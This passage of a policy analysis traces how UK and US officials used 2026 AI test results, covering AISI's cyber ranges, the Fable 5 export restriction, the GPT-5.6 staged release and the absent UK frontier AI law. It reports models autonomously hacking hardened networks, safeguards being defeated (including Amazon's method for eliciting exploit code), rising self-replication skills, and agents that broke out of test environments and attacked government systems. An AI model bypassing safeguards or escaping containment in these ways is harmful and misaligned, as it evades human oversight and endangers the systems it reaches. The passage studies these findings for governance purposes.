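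AISI's further tests confirmed the ministers' expectation that other companies would follow Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and attributed the trend to general improvements in programming and autonomy. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It was still unclear at that point whether Mythos marked a lasting change of pace or a single jump.

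### The Frontier AI Trends Report as a contrast

The Trends Report draws on far more evidence than the Mythos test. AISI had examined more than 30 models over two years, in areas from hacking and biology to emotional dependence on chatbots. Some of its findings were at least as worrying as those of April:

- People without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model rather than only the internet.
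- AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months before.
- Success rates on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

AISI said its aim was to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding of AI. It made no recommendations and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

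The clearest sign of the Trends Report's influence on the 2026 warnings is the eight-month doubling time, which Kendall and Jarvis used without naming the report. Ministers could have got the number directly from AISI, however, so it is stronger evidence that they used AISI's measurements than that they used the report. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, also mentions briefings and exercises for national security partners and other parts of government. Officials had probably seen much of the evidence months before the public did, so counting citations of the report would miss any decisions they based on that evidence.

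The number became useful to ministers when they could compare it with a newer one and link both to a model in the news. In December 2025, it showed a trend that required no specific response by any specific date. Four months later, businesses were asking what Mythos Preview meant for them, and ministers had to answer. This difference is to be expected under Weiss's conditions for direct use.

### Zero Energy and the warning of December 2026

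The Mythos result also led AISI to change its plans, which is a small-scale example of direct use. In April the institute concluded that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and it said it would build harder ones.

One of the new ranges was Zero Energy, the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the company's offices, administrators and researchers had separate groups of accounts and machines, that internal traffic was encrypted or signed, and that the machines had automated protection. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route for an attacker.

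Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to obtain the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator, which would give it control of that section. The model had to find its own method.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
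| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

All three models are OpenAI's. The AI Security Institute (AISI) called the results evidence of a rapid advance since April in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

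AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with these models. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the intrusion. Zorz lists other weaknesses, including that the testers had disabled an important Windows protection for technical reasons and that the network lacked the cloud services most organisations use. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI therefore treated the models as attackers who already had a foothold in the network, and it plans to test entry from outside separately. It still believes the models can probably do more, and regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

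The day before AISI published, Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wanted a G20 agreement in 2027, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), which also quotes AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". On the day he spoke, his office published a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated 29 November. Because the letter was written the day before the hearing, it may have been meant to support what he already planned to say. He also spoke mainly about control over AI rather than hacking, so his appeal is poor evidence that the Zero Energy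 result changed policy.

The NCSC's response is much more closely connected to the test. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), writing that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called AISI's result a significant step up and advised organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

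Anthropic's announcement was a strong rival explanation for the April letter, but a company announcement is a weaker one for the December post. According to Thesis9, OpenAI disclosed on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, its highest. The NCSC published its warning two weeks later, on the same day that AISI published its results. The NCSC had helped to review the range and must have known that the results were coming, so the two bodies very likely planned their posts together. The NCSC had been warning about AI-assisted attacks throughout November and would surely have continued without Zero Energy, but this warning, which claimed a step change, depended on the test.

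The post's advice was also more demanding than the ministers' requests in April. It was not entirely new, since the NCSC had published guidance by mid-May on preparing for a wave of security fixes. The post was guidance, so organisations had no legal duty to follow it.

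## Influence that outsiders cannot check: unpublished assessments and US model releases

The NCSC's December warning is easy to trace to a test because AISI published its results the same day. American officials also had new models tested in 2026, and two companies held back or withdrew products in the meantime. The US government does not appear to have published any of the results. The American decisions were the most forceful of the year and the hardest to explain from public documents.

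Assessments that bear on a release often concern products that are not yet public and may describe working methods of attack, so the developer and the government both have reasons to keep them private. Governments can publish broad reports in full because those contain little of this material. Outsiders are therefore least likely to see the assessments that are closest to a decision. Suppose a government makes ten assessments in a year, publishes seven that bear on no pending decision, and withholds three that each stopped a release. A researcher would see only the seven that had no effect and might conclude that officials ignore their own experts. The British record probably has a similar gap, since AISI has shared most of its results inside government.

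Secrecy can also make influence look greater than it was. A minister who says that unpublished expert tests guided her decision gets credit for consulting the evidence, but outsiders cannot check whether the tests supported the decision.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat these safeguards before the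 launch.

Three days later, the government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

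The evidence came from Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed no ability unique to its new model. It had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but the government has not published a competing analysis.

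Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It says the classifier blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for about 100 approved users in the United States, according to Capacity's *Fable5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance on Anthropic model ban* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

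Anthropic also wrote that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, which is part of the department's standards institute, NIST. If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that its own department had treated as too weak to leave in public use. The officials behind the directive may not have asked CAISI first, or they may have known something that Anthropic did not. CAISI's report and its date would help to settle this.

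### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an ordinary public launch for GPT-5.6, its next family of models. Two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology policy, asked it to stagger the release, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, which cites The Information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Two days later OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) confirms that the company showed officials the models' capabilities beforehand and limited the launch at their request.

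More tests and meetings followed. A source told Axios that CAISI did the testing and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, also reported that the administration had approved a wide release. OpenAI scheduled the release for the following day (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

OpenAI also gave its own reason for the phased release. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three models, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the components of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. That put it below the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, but OpenAI said that such tests could not capture every way of using a model, and that this uncertainty was one reason to release it in phases. Altman called the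 limited preview "bad news" on social media and attributed it to the government's request. Both explanations may be true, but anyone who read only the first would not know that officials had asked for the limited release.

### Delayed for testing, or changed by a finding?

A government may hold back a model to give its testers time or because of what they have found. Only the second case uses a finding directly. In the first, officials act on a suspicion, and the release is late even if the tests find nothing. Comparing what the company planned to release before the tests with what it released afterwards can help distinguish the two. A new safeguard or a permanently smaller group of users would suggest that a finding affected the release.

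OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available about two weeks later than planned, and CAISI tested it during the delay. There is no public sign that CAISI's results led the company to change the models or their safeguards. The results may still have mattered, because a bad one could have prolonged the delay. Because the results are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether approval depended on them or the tests were a formality.

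Amazon's finding did change the release of Fable 5, because Anthropic built its new classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported. But a private company produced that report, so it does not count as a scanning product. Government testers had examined the safeguards before launch, and whatever they found did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model or the Commerce Department from restricting it three days later.

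CAISI's tests could have influenced the decision to lift the controls. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. This is a claim that the tests were used directly, and Lutnick benefits most from it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government evaluators and computing power for their tests, and these promises may have mattered as much as any test result. CAISI's opinion was probably not enough by itself, since Capacity reported on 29 June that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks, had yet to sign off.

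| Date in 2026 | Decision | Evidence known to have come first | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report | A private finding prompted the decision |
| 26 June | Government clears Mythos 5 for selected US users | A review whose contents are unknown | Open |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | OpenAI's briefing on the models' capabilities | Delay that allowed further testing |
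| 30 June | Government lifts the controls on Anthropic | CAISI's tests, according to Anthropic | Possible direct use |
| By 8 July | Administration approves wide release of GPT-5.6 | CAISI's tests, according to an unnamed source | Possible direct use, with no known change to the models |

Politics is another rival explanation. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months over guardrails on its models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes much of what Trump does, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this history gives the public little reason to trust the administration's motives, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It also reads the directive as an implicit threat that made OpenAI more cooperative. That may be partly right, but Axios's source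 said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost access to its models, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation.

### A framework that only companies have seen

President Trump had ordered a more regular process ten days before the directive. His executive order of 2 June, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, in which the NSA's director would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It gave them the same deadline to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

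Trump cited no test or assessment in the order. The Center for American Progress traces the order to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic says it worked closely with several agencies as they developed the approach. AISI published its test of the model that same month, so officials in Washington could have relied on a government assessment or on what the company told them privately. Outsiders cannot tell which from the order's text.

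The order does not name CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role through NIST. Yet CAISI tested both companies' products that June. It had also signed agreements on 5 May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered tests before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Anthropic described nearly two years of similar work with the government. It is unclear how officials now divide the testing between CAISI and the NSA.

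The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress says the June restrictions starkly contradict that promise. The clause limits only the powers that the section creates, however, and the government imposed the restrictions through export controls. Even so, a company that has watched the government force a rival's product offline may not regard a request for early access as voluntary.

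The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents. The order had classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials showed companies the final text at a meeting the next day but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

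According to people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and neither term is clearly defined. Several officials, rather than one office, review each model. The framework limits employees' access to models during the review and requires detailed logs of who uses them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release, which would make the tests more informative about the final product but leave less time to fix any problems the tests revealed.

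There are good arguments for keeping parts of this system secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. Those arguments apply less to the procedure, such as which agency decides and how a company can appeal. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Secrecy may also weaken the system. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry worried firms would know too little to take part if they had not seen the framework.

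If the framework works as planned, the government will test many of the most important American models before release, and outsiders will mostly learn only whether a model came out on time or late. Citations will be of little help in tracing the tests' influence. Researchers can see that the Center for American Progress describes frontier models in almost exactly the words that the British government adopted for the Bletchley summit in 2023, because that definition was published. They cannot trace a classified threshold in this way, however many releases it affects.

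### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee oversees all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

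None of the four layers gives a government tester a role or refers to a government assessment. The passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) do not cite CAISI's tests or the August framework as a reason for the commitments. The commitment most clearly linked to evidence is a promise that models will not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects it to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had themselves disclosed, in which their own models reached beyond their test environments. Officials may have brought private assessments to the negotiations, but these incidents already gave the companies enough reason to include the promise.

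## Non-use: risk findings and the missing UK law

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models offline on evidence it has not published. The UK has published much of its evidence, and its politicians have talked about binding rules for the largest AI developers since early 2024, but by early December 2026 the UK government had not introduced a bill. The lack of a bill suggests non-use but does not prove it, because a law can be missing for reasons other than ministers having the findings and setting them aside.

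### Unseen, outweighed or postponed

Suppose an engineer reports that a town's bridge is weak, and a year later nobody has repaired it. The council may never have received the report, may have read it and spent the money on a school instead, or may have voted for the repair and then postponed it until next year. Someone driving over the bridge couldn't tell which of these had happened.

An *unseen finding* never reached anyone with the power to act, so it does not count as non-use. A circulation list, or a minister quoting the finding, is enough to show that it did reach them. An *outweighed finding* reached decision-makers, but they gave priority to something else. They often say what that was, although their public reason may not be the one that persuaded them. A *postponed decision* should leave signs of continuing work, such as a consultation, a draft bill or a date.

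Postponement can turn into refusal without anyone announcing it. If the council delays the repair every year and never draws up plans, it has in effect chosen the school. Weiss's point that decisions build up through small steps also applies to decisions not to act.

British ministers clearly saw the main findings. AISI was part of the department responsible for the promised bill, the government helped to run the International AI Safety Report, and in April 2026 two ministers quoted AISI's results to businesses. Some unpublished results may have reached only officials. It is less clear whether ministers postponed the law or decided against it.

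### From a manifesto promise to no bill

The Conservative government had left room for binding rules on the largest developers, and Steptoe's *The UK's AI framework still in developmental stages* describes a plan to base these rules on AISI's findings. This would have been a clear example of direct use, but ministers lost office before carrying it out. A member of the House of Lords had also proposed a wider AI bill, which fell when Parliament dissolved in May 2024 for the general election.

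Labour went further in opposition. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who would become technology secretary that summer, said a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. In June he described this as turning the existing voluntary code into law, in remarks quoted in Harbottle & Lewis' *The King’s Speech and the AI Bill*. The party's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The plan was fairly modest, since it would mostly have required the companies to do what they had already said they would do.

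After Labour won the election, the King's Speech of 17 July 2024 set out the government's legislative programme. On regulating developers of the most powerful AI models, it said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". UKTN (2024) pointed out that this was not an explicit commitment to a bill. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, had been expected to introduce one, but that the government pulled it at the last minute for undisclosed reasons. Taylor Wessing (2024) found it curious that the background notes to the speech did not explain what a law might cover.

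The planned bill then grew in scope. Kyle had told technology executives that it would focus on large language models, and it would also have made AISI an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. By September 2024 the AI minister, Feryal Clark, was talking about legislating on developers' use of copyrighted material, which was a separate and bitter dispute. In June 2025 the government reportedly delayed the bill by at least a year to write a broader one covering both safety and copyright (Tech Monitor, *UK defers AI regulation bill*).

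At that point the evidence still fits a postponement, because Kyle was promising a bill in the next session of Parliament. Ministers' answers to parliamentary questions soon suggested a different view. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would receive statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied by describing AI's economic benefits and said that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". Under this principle the medicines regulator, for example, would oversee software that diagnoses patients, whichever model it runs on. When a peer asked in October about giving AISI binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, acknowledged that the most advanced systems posed distinct risks but repeated the principle.

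The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not mention an AI bill, an omission that IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* called conspicuous. Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government was instead dealing with AI through sector-specific reforms and *regulatory sandboxes*, which let companies test products under adapted rules and close supervision. In its briefing notes, the government described the sandboxes as helpful where existing rules slowed innovation. Ministers had promised new duties for developers two years earlier, but were now mainly offering to make existing duties easier to meet.

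Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and spread responsibility for technology across government in his first week (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). He also abolished the technology department, parts of which had still not been reassigned in September (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). That month the MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could outmanoeuvre human control. The government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

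| Step | Date | Latest major risk report or test |
|---|---|---|
| King's Speech offers to "seek" legislation, with no bill | 17 July 2024 | Interim International AI Safety Report, two months before |
| Ministers reportedly postpone the bill by at least a year | June 2025 | First full edition, four months before |
| King's Speech omits an AI bill | May 2026 | Second edition, three months before; AISI's Mythos Preview test, one month before |
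| Government declines to back a ban on superintelligence | 8 September 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report, two months before |
| New AI measures, without a frontier AI bill | 12 October 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report, three months before |
| Business secretary argues against relying on a domestic law | By 6 December 2026 | AISI's Zero Energy results, less than a week before |

These dates give no evidence that a risk report brought the law closer. Labour made its promise before the interim International AI Safety Report came out, and retreated from that promise as the evidence accumulated. The dates are weaker evidence that ministers disregarded any particular report. Governments choose the bills for a King's Speech well in advance, so the Mythos Preview test probably came too late to affect the one in May 2026. But ministers had the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety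 Report for more than a year before that speech, so the same explanation does not apply to it.

### Testing by agreement

AISI can test a model only if the developer lets it, because no law has given it a right of access. When the UK government founded the institute in 2023, it argued that governments could regulate effectively only once they understood the technology better, which implied that rules might follow the research. Three years later, in October 2026, AISI still told developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

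Voluntary testing has worked better than one might expect. Anthropic let AISI examine Mythos Preview when almost nobody else outside the company could, and OpenAI's models went through the Zero Energy test with their safeguards off. Companies may well be more open with scientists who cannot fine them. A research institute also recruits people from AI companies more easily than an inspectorate might. Other governments have copied the idea. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) counts seven more institutes in two years, including ones in Japan and Canada.

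A company can stop cooperating whenever it likes. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also leaves open what happens when AISI considers a model dangerous and the developer does not. AISI cannot order anyone to fix the weak safeguards it finds. Developers with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer, and British companies may be using models every day from developers that never approach AISI.

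Access may also depend on the US government. The British government said in October that AISI's tests of the newest models followed work with developers "and the US Government". An arrangement that relies on the goodwill of a few American companies and their government could end for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

Voluntary access has worked well enough that compulsion might add little at first. There is a much stronger case for a law governing what happens after a bad test result. Parliament could keep AISI as a research body and give another regulator the power to delay a release, so that the scientists would not also be the enforcers. Some companies would probably still become more guarded, because their test results could be used against them. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, thinks compulsory testing before release is worth that kind of drawback, and complains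 that Britain has stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI.

### The measures of 12 October 2026

Pressure for a law rose sharply in early autumn. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. There were also more reports of AI agents built by American companies attacking government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

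Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, at first resisted a bill. He told Labour's party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated copyright law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a civil claim from the owners. Narayan's argument also does not apply to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK.

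By 12 October Narayan's tone had changed. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). He compared the moment to 1833 to show that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors that year because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. But unlike those inspectors, AISI has no frontier AI law to enforce.

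The package announced that day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), contains one firm expansion, of the government's use of frontier AI in its own cyber defence, and several plans to explore further measures. The government would consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI-related threats to essential services, including systems that evade human oversight. Officials would examine how organisations could report near misses, and AISI and the NCSC would work on how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. Help for *AI verification*, meaning independent checks on developers' claims about their systems, would come later.

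The expansion is the part most clearly based on a government test. Two pilots had helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and ministers cited that result as the reason to continue. This counts as direct use, but the decision was easy because the government owned the systems, the benefit was visible and no company had to agree.

For the rest of the package, ministers relied more on what might happen than on measurements. The Cabinet Office warned that an incident involving agents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. In his speech, Narayan referred to the "extraordinary predictions" that companies and their employees had made in recent weeks. Industry warnings and the recent incidents therefore explain the timing at least as well as AISI's work does, although AISI was among the bodies that issued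 the announcement.

AISI warned in its own paper of the same day that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing a model, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing those risks. If a future law required tests only before public release, a model could cause damage during its developer's internal use before anyone had to test it.

### The committee's ten gaps

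The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November. Its members come from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties, and its chair, Liam Byrne, belongs to the governing party. They wrote plainly that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and they listed ten gaps:

- no definition of acceptable harms or of risk thresholds;
- no statutory power to obtain access to models;
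- no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
- too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release;
- no requirement to provide evidence of safety before release;
- no compulsory reporting of incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
- inadequate liability and redress;
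- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The gap on irreversible releases mainly concerns *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The committee noted that Chinese developers were producing more of these models, which were easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. California's SB 53 already covers incident reporting and whistleblowers, and partly covers internal use, so some of these gaps are specific to Britain.

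The committee thought more than one statute would be needed. It suggested combining targeted rules with a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It asked the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

The committee's summary cites incidents as evidence of danger, saying that agents had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. The opening chapter adds a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, about hostile actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. The summary mentions AISI chiefly as an institution that Parliament should strengthen. AISI's test results may have influenced the witnesses, but the members evidently thought real incidents would be more persuasive.

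The committee also argued for regulation on economic grounds. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and argued that the country would gain this only if people trusted the technology. The government normally has two months to reply to a committee report, so it is too early to count this one as a case of non-use.

### The letter from AISI's directors

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the institute published the letter the next day at his request. Of the three documents, the letter relies most directly on tests. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the letter cited the shrinking doubling time for hacking tasks and said the strongest models released since February were improving even faster.

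The directors' main conclusion went well beyond hacking: they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They said AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. The hacking results only partly support their main conclusion, since a model that breaks into networks faster is not necessarily harder to supervise.

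Burnham quoted the conclusion to MPs, including the uncertainty. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and four international guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. He hoped to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office also listed domestic plans to pass the cyber bill, review departments' defences and spend another £500 million on AI testing and protection. The bill would make operators of essential services, such as hospitals and energy companies, report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the list contained no bill for AI developers.

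His plan to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency was public by early October, so the letter served as justification for that decision but cannot have caused it. The letter may have affected the choice of guardrails or the creation of the cabinet committee, which were newer. A more obvious cause of the domestic reviews is the recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled.

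The guardrails on openness and independent checks closely match several of the gaps the committee identified. Burnham and the committee so far agreed on much of what developers should do, but they differed over whether Parliament should require it now or governments should first seek an international agreement.

### Why there is still no law

Until mid-2025, the British government can fairly be described as postponing legislation. After that, it published no draft and included no bill in its next legislative programme, so it seems more likely that ministers knew about the risks and gave other things more weight. Notes of the decisions in July 2024 and June 2025 could change this interpretation, especially if they showed that officials had a narrow bill ready and kept working on it.

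Changes of government explain some of the delay. The 2024 election ended the Conservative plan, and in the summer of 2026 Burnham's reorganisation must have occupied many of the people who would have worked on a bill. But neither change explains the delay between the King's Speeches of 2024 and 2026, when the same prime minister was in office throughout.

Growth is the best-documented reason for the absence of a law in those two years. Clark gave it when she answered the question about AISI's powers, and the 2026 sandboxes are consistent with it. But the government had not always treated safety as an obstacle to growth. In a statement in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said of the plan for AI-led prosperity that "none of that is possible" without mitigating the risks. Growth explains less about Burnham, who put the cost of living, regional power and social care first.

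The government's older preference for regulating AI where people use it probably mattered too. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a research history of British policy, traces the "pro-innovation" strategy to 2022, before any of these risk reports. Officials therefore already had an approach to regulating AI and did not need a new one each time a report arrived. The decision to combine safety with copyright delayed legislation further, because a small bill that companies largely agreed on now had to wait for a large one that divided them.

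The influence of relations with the United States is harder to assess, since ministers would have good reasons not to mention it. eWeek described the renaming of AISI in February 2025 as part of a move towards American policy, and the postponement followed four months later. That timing is consistent with American influence, but equally consistent with the growth explanation. By June 2026 the US government was itself restricting models, which should have made a British duty to share test data look mild. Still, an American government that controls its own companies may object when another country controls them. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China for global guardrails. That gives Burnham a reason to avoid a quarrel before the G20 summit.

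Doubts about the evidence explain the lack of a UK law better in 2023 than in 2026. Sunak refused to rush to regulate partly because so little was understood. As prime minister, Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He is therefore not waiting for better proof of danger, and his ministers' doubts are about the remedy.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, expressed those doubts in early December. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee accepted that they were beyond the UK's jurisdiction. But the EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell their models in Europe, and several large American developers backed its code of practice. Britain is a smaller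 market and has less leverage. Reynolds's objection is a strong argument against any British attempt to stop a company from building a model in California, but a much weaker one against a duty to share test data, which Kyle promised in 2024.

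## What research on foresight predicts, and how these cases compare

The missing British law would not surprise people who study how governments use foresight. *Foresight* is organised thinking about possible futures, meant to improve present decisions, and horizon scanning is one form of it. Governments have practised it for decades, but good studies of its effects are scarce. Most came out before the first government papers on frontier AI, so their findings can serve as predictions made without knowledge of the AI cases.

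### Why earlier British scanning had little effect

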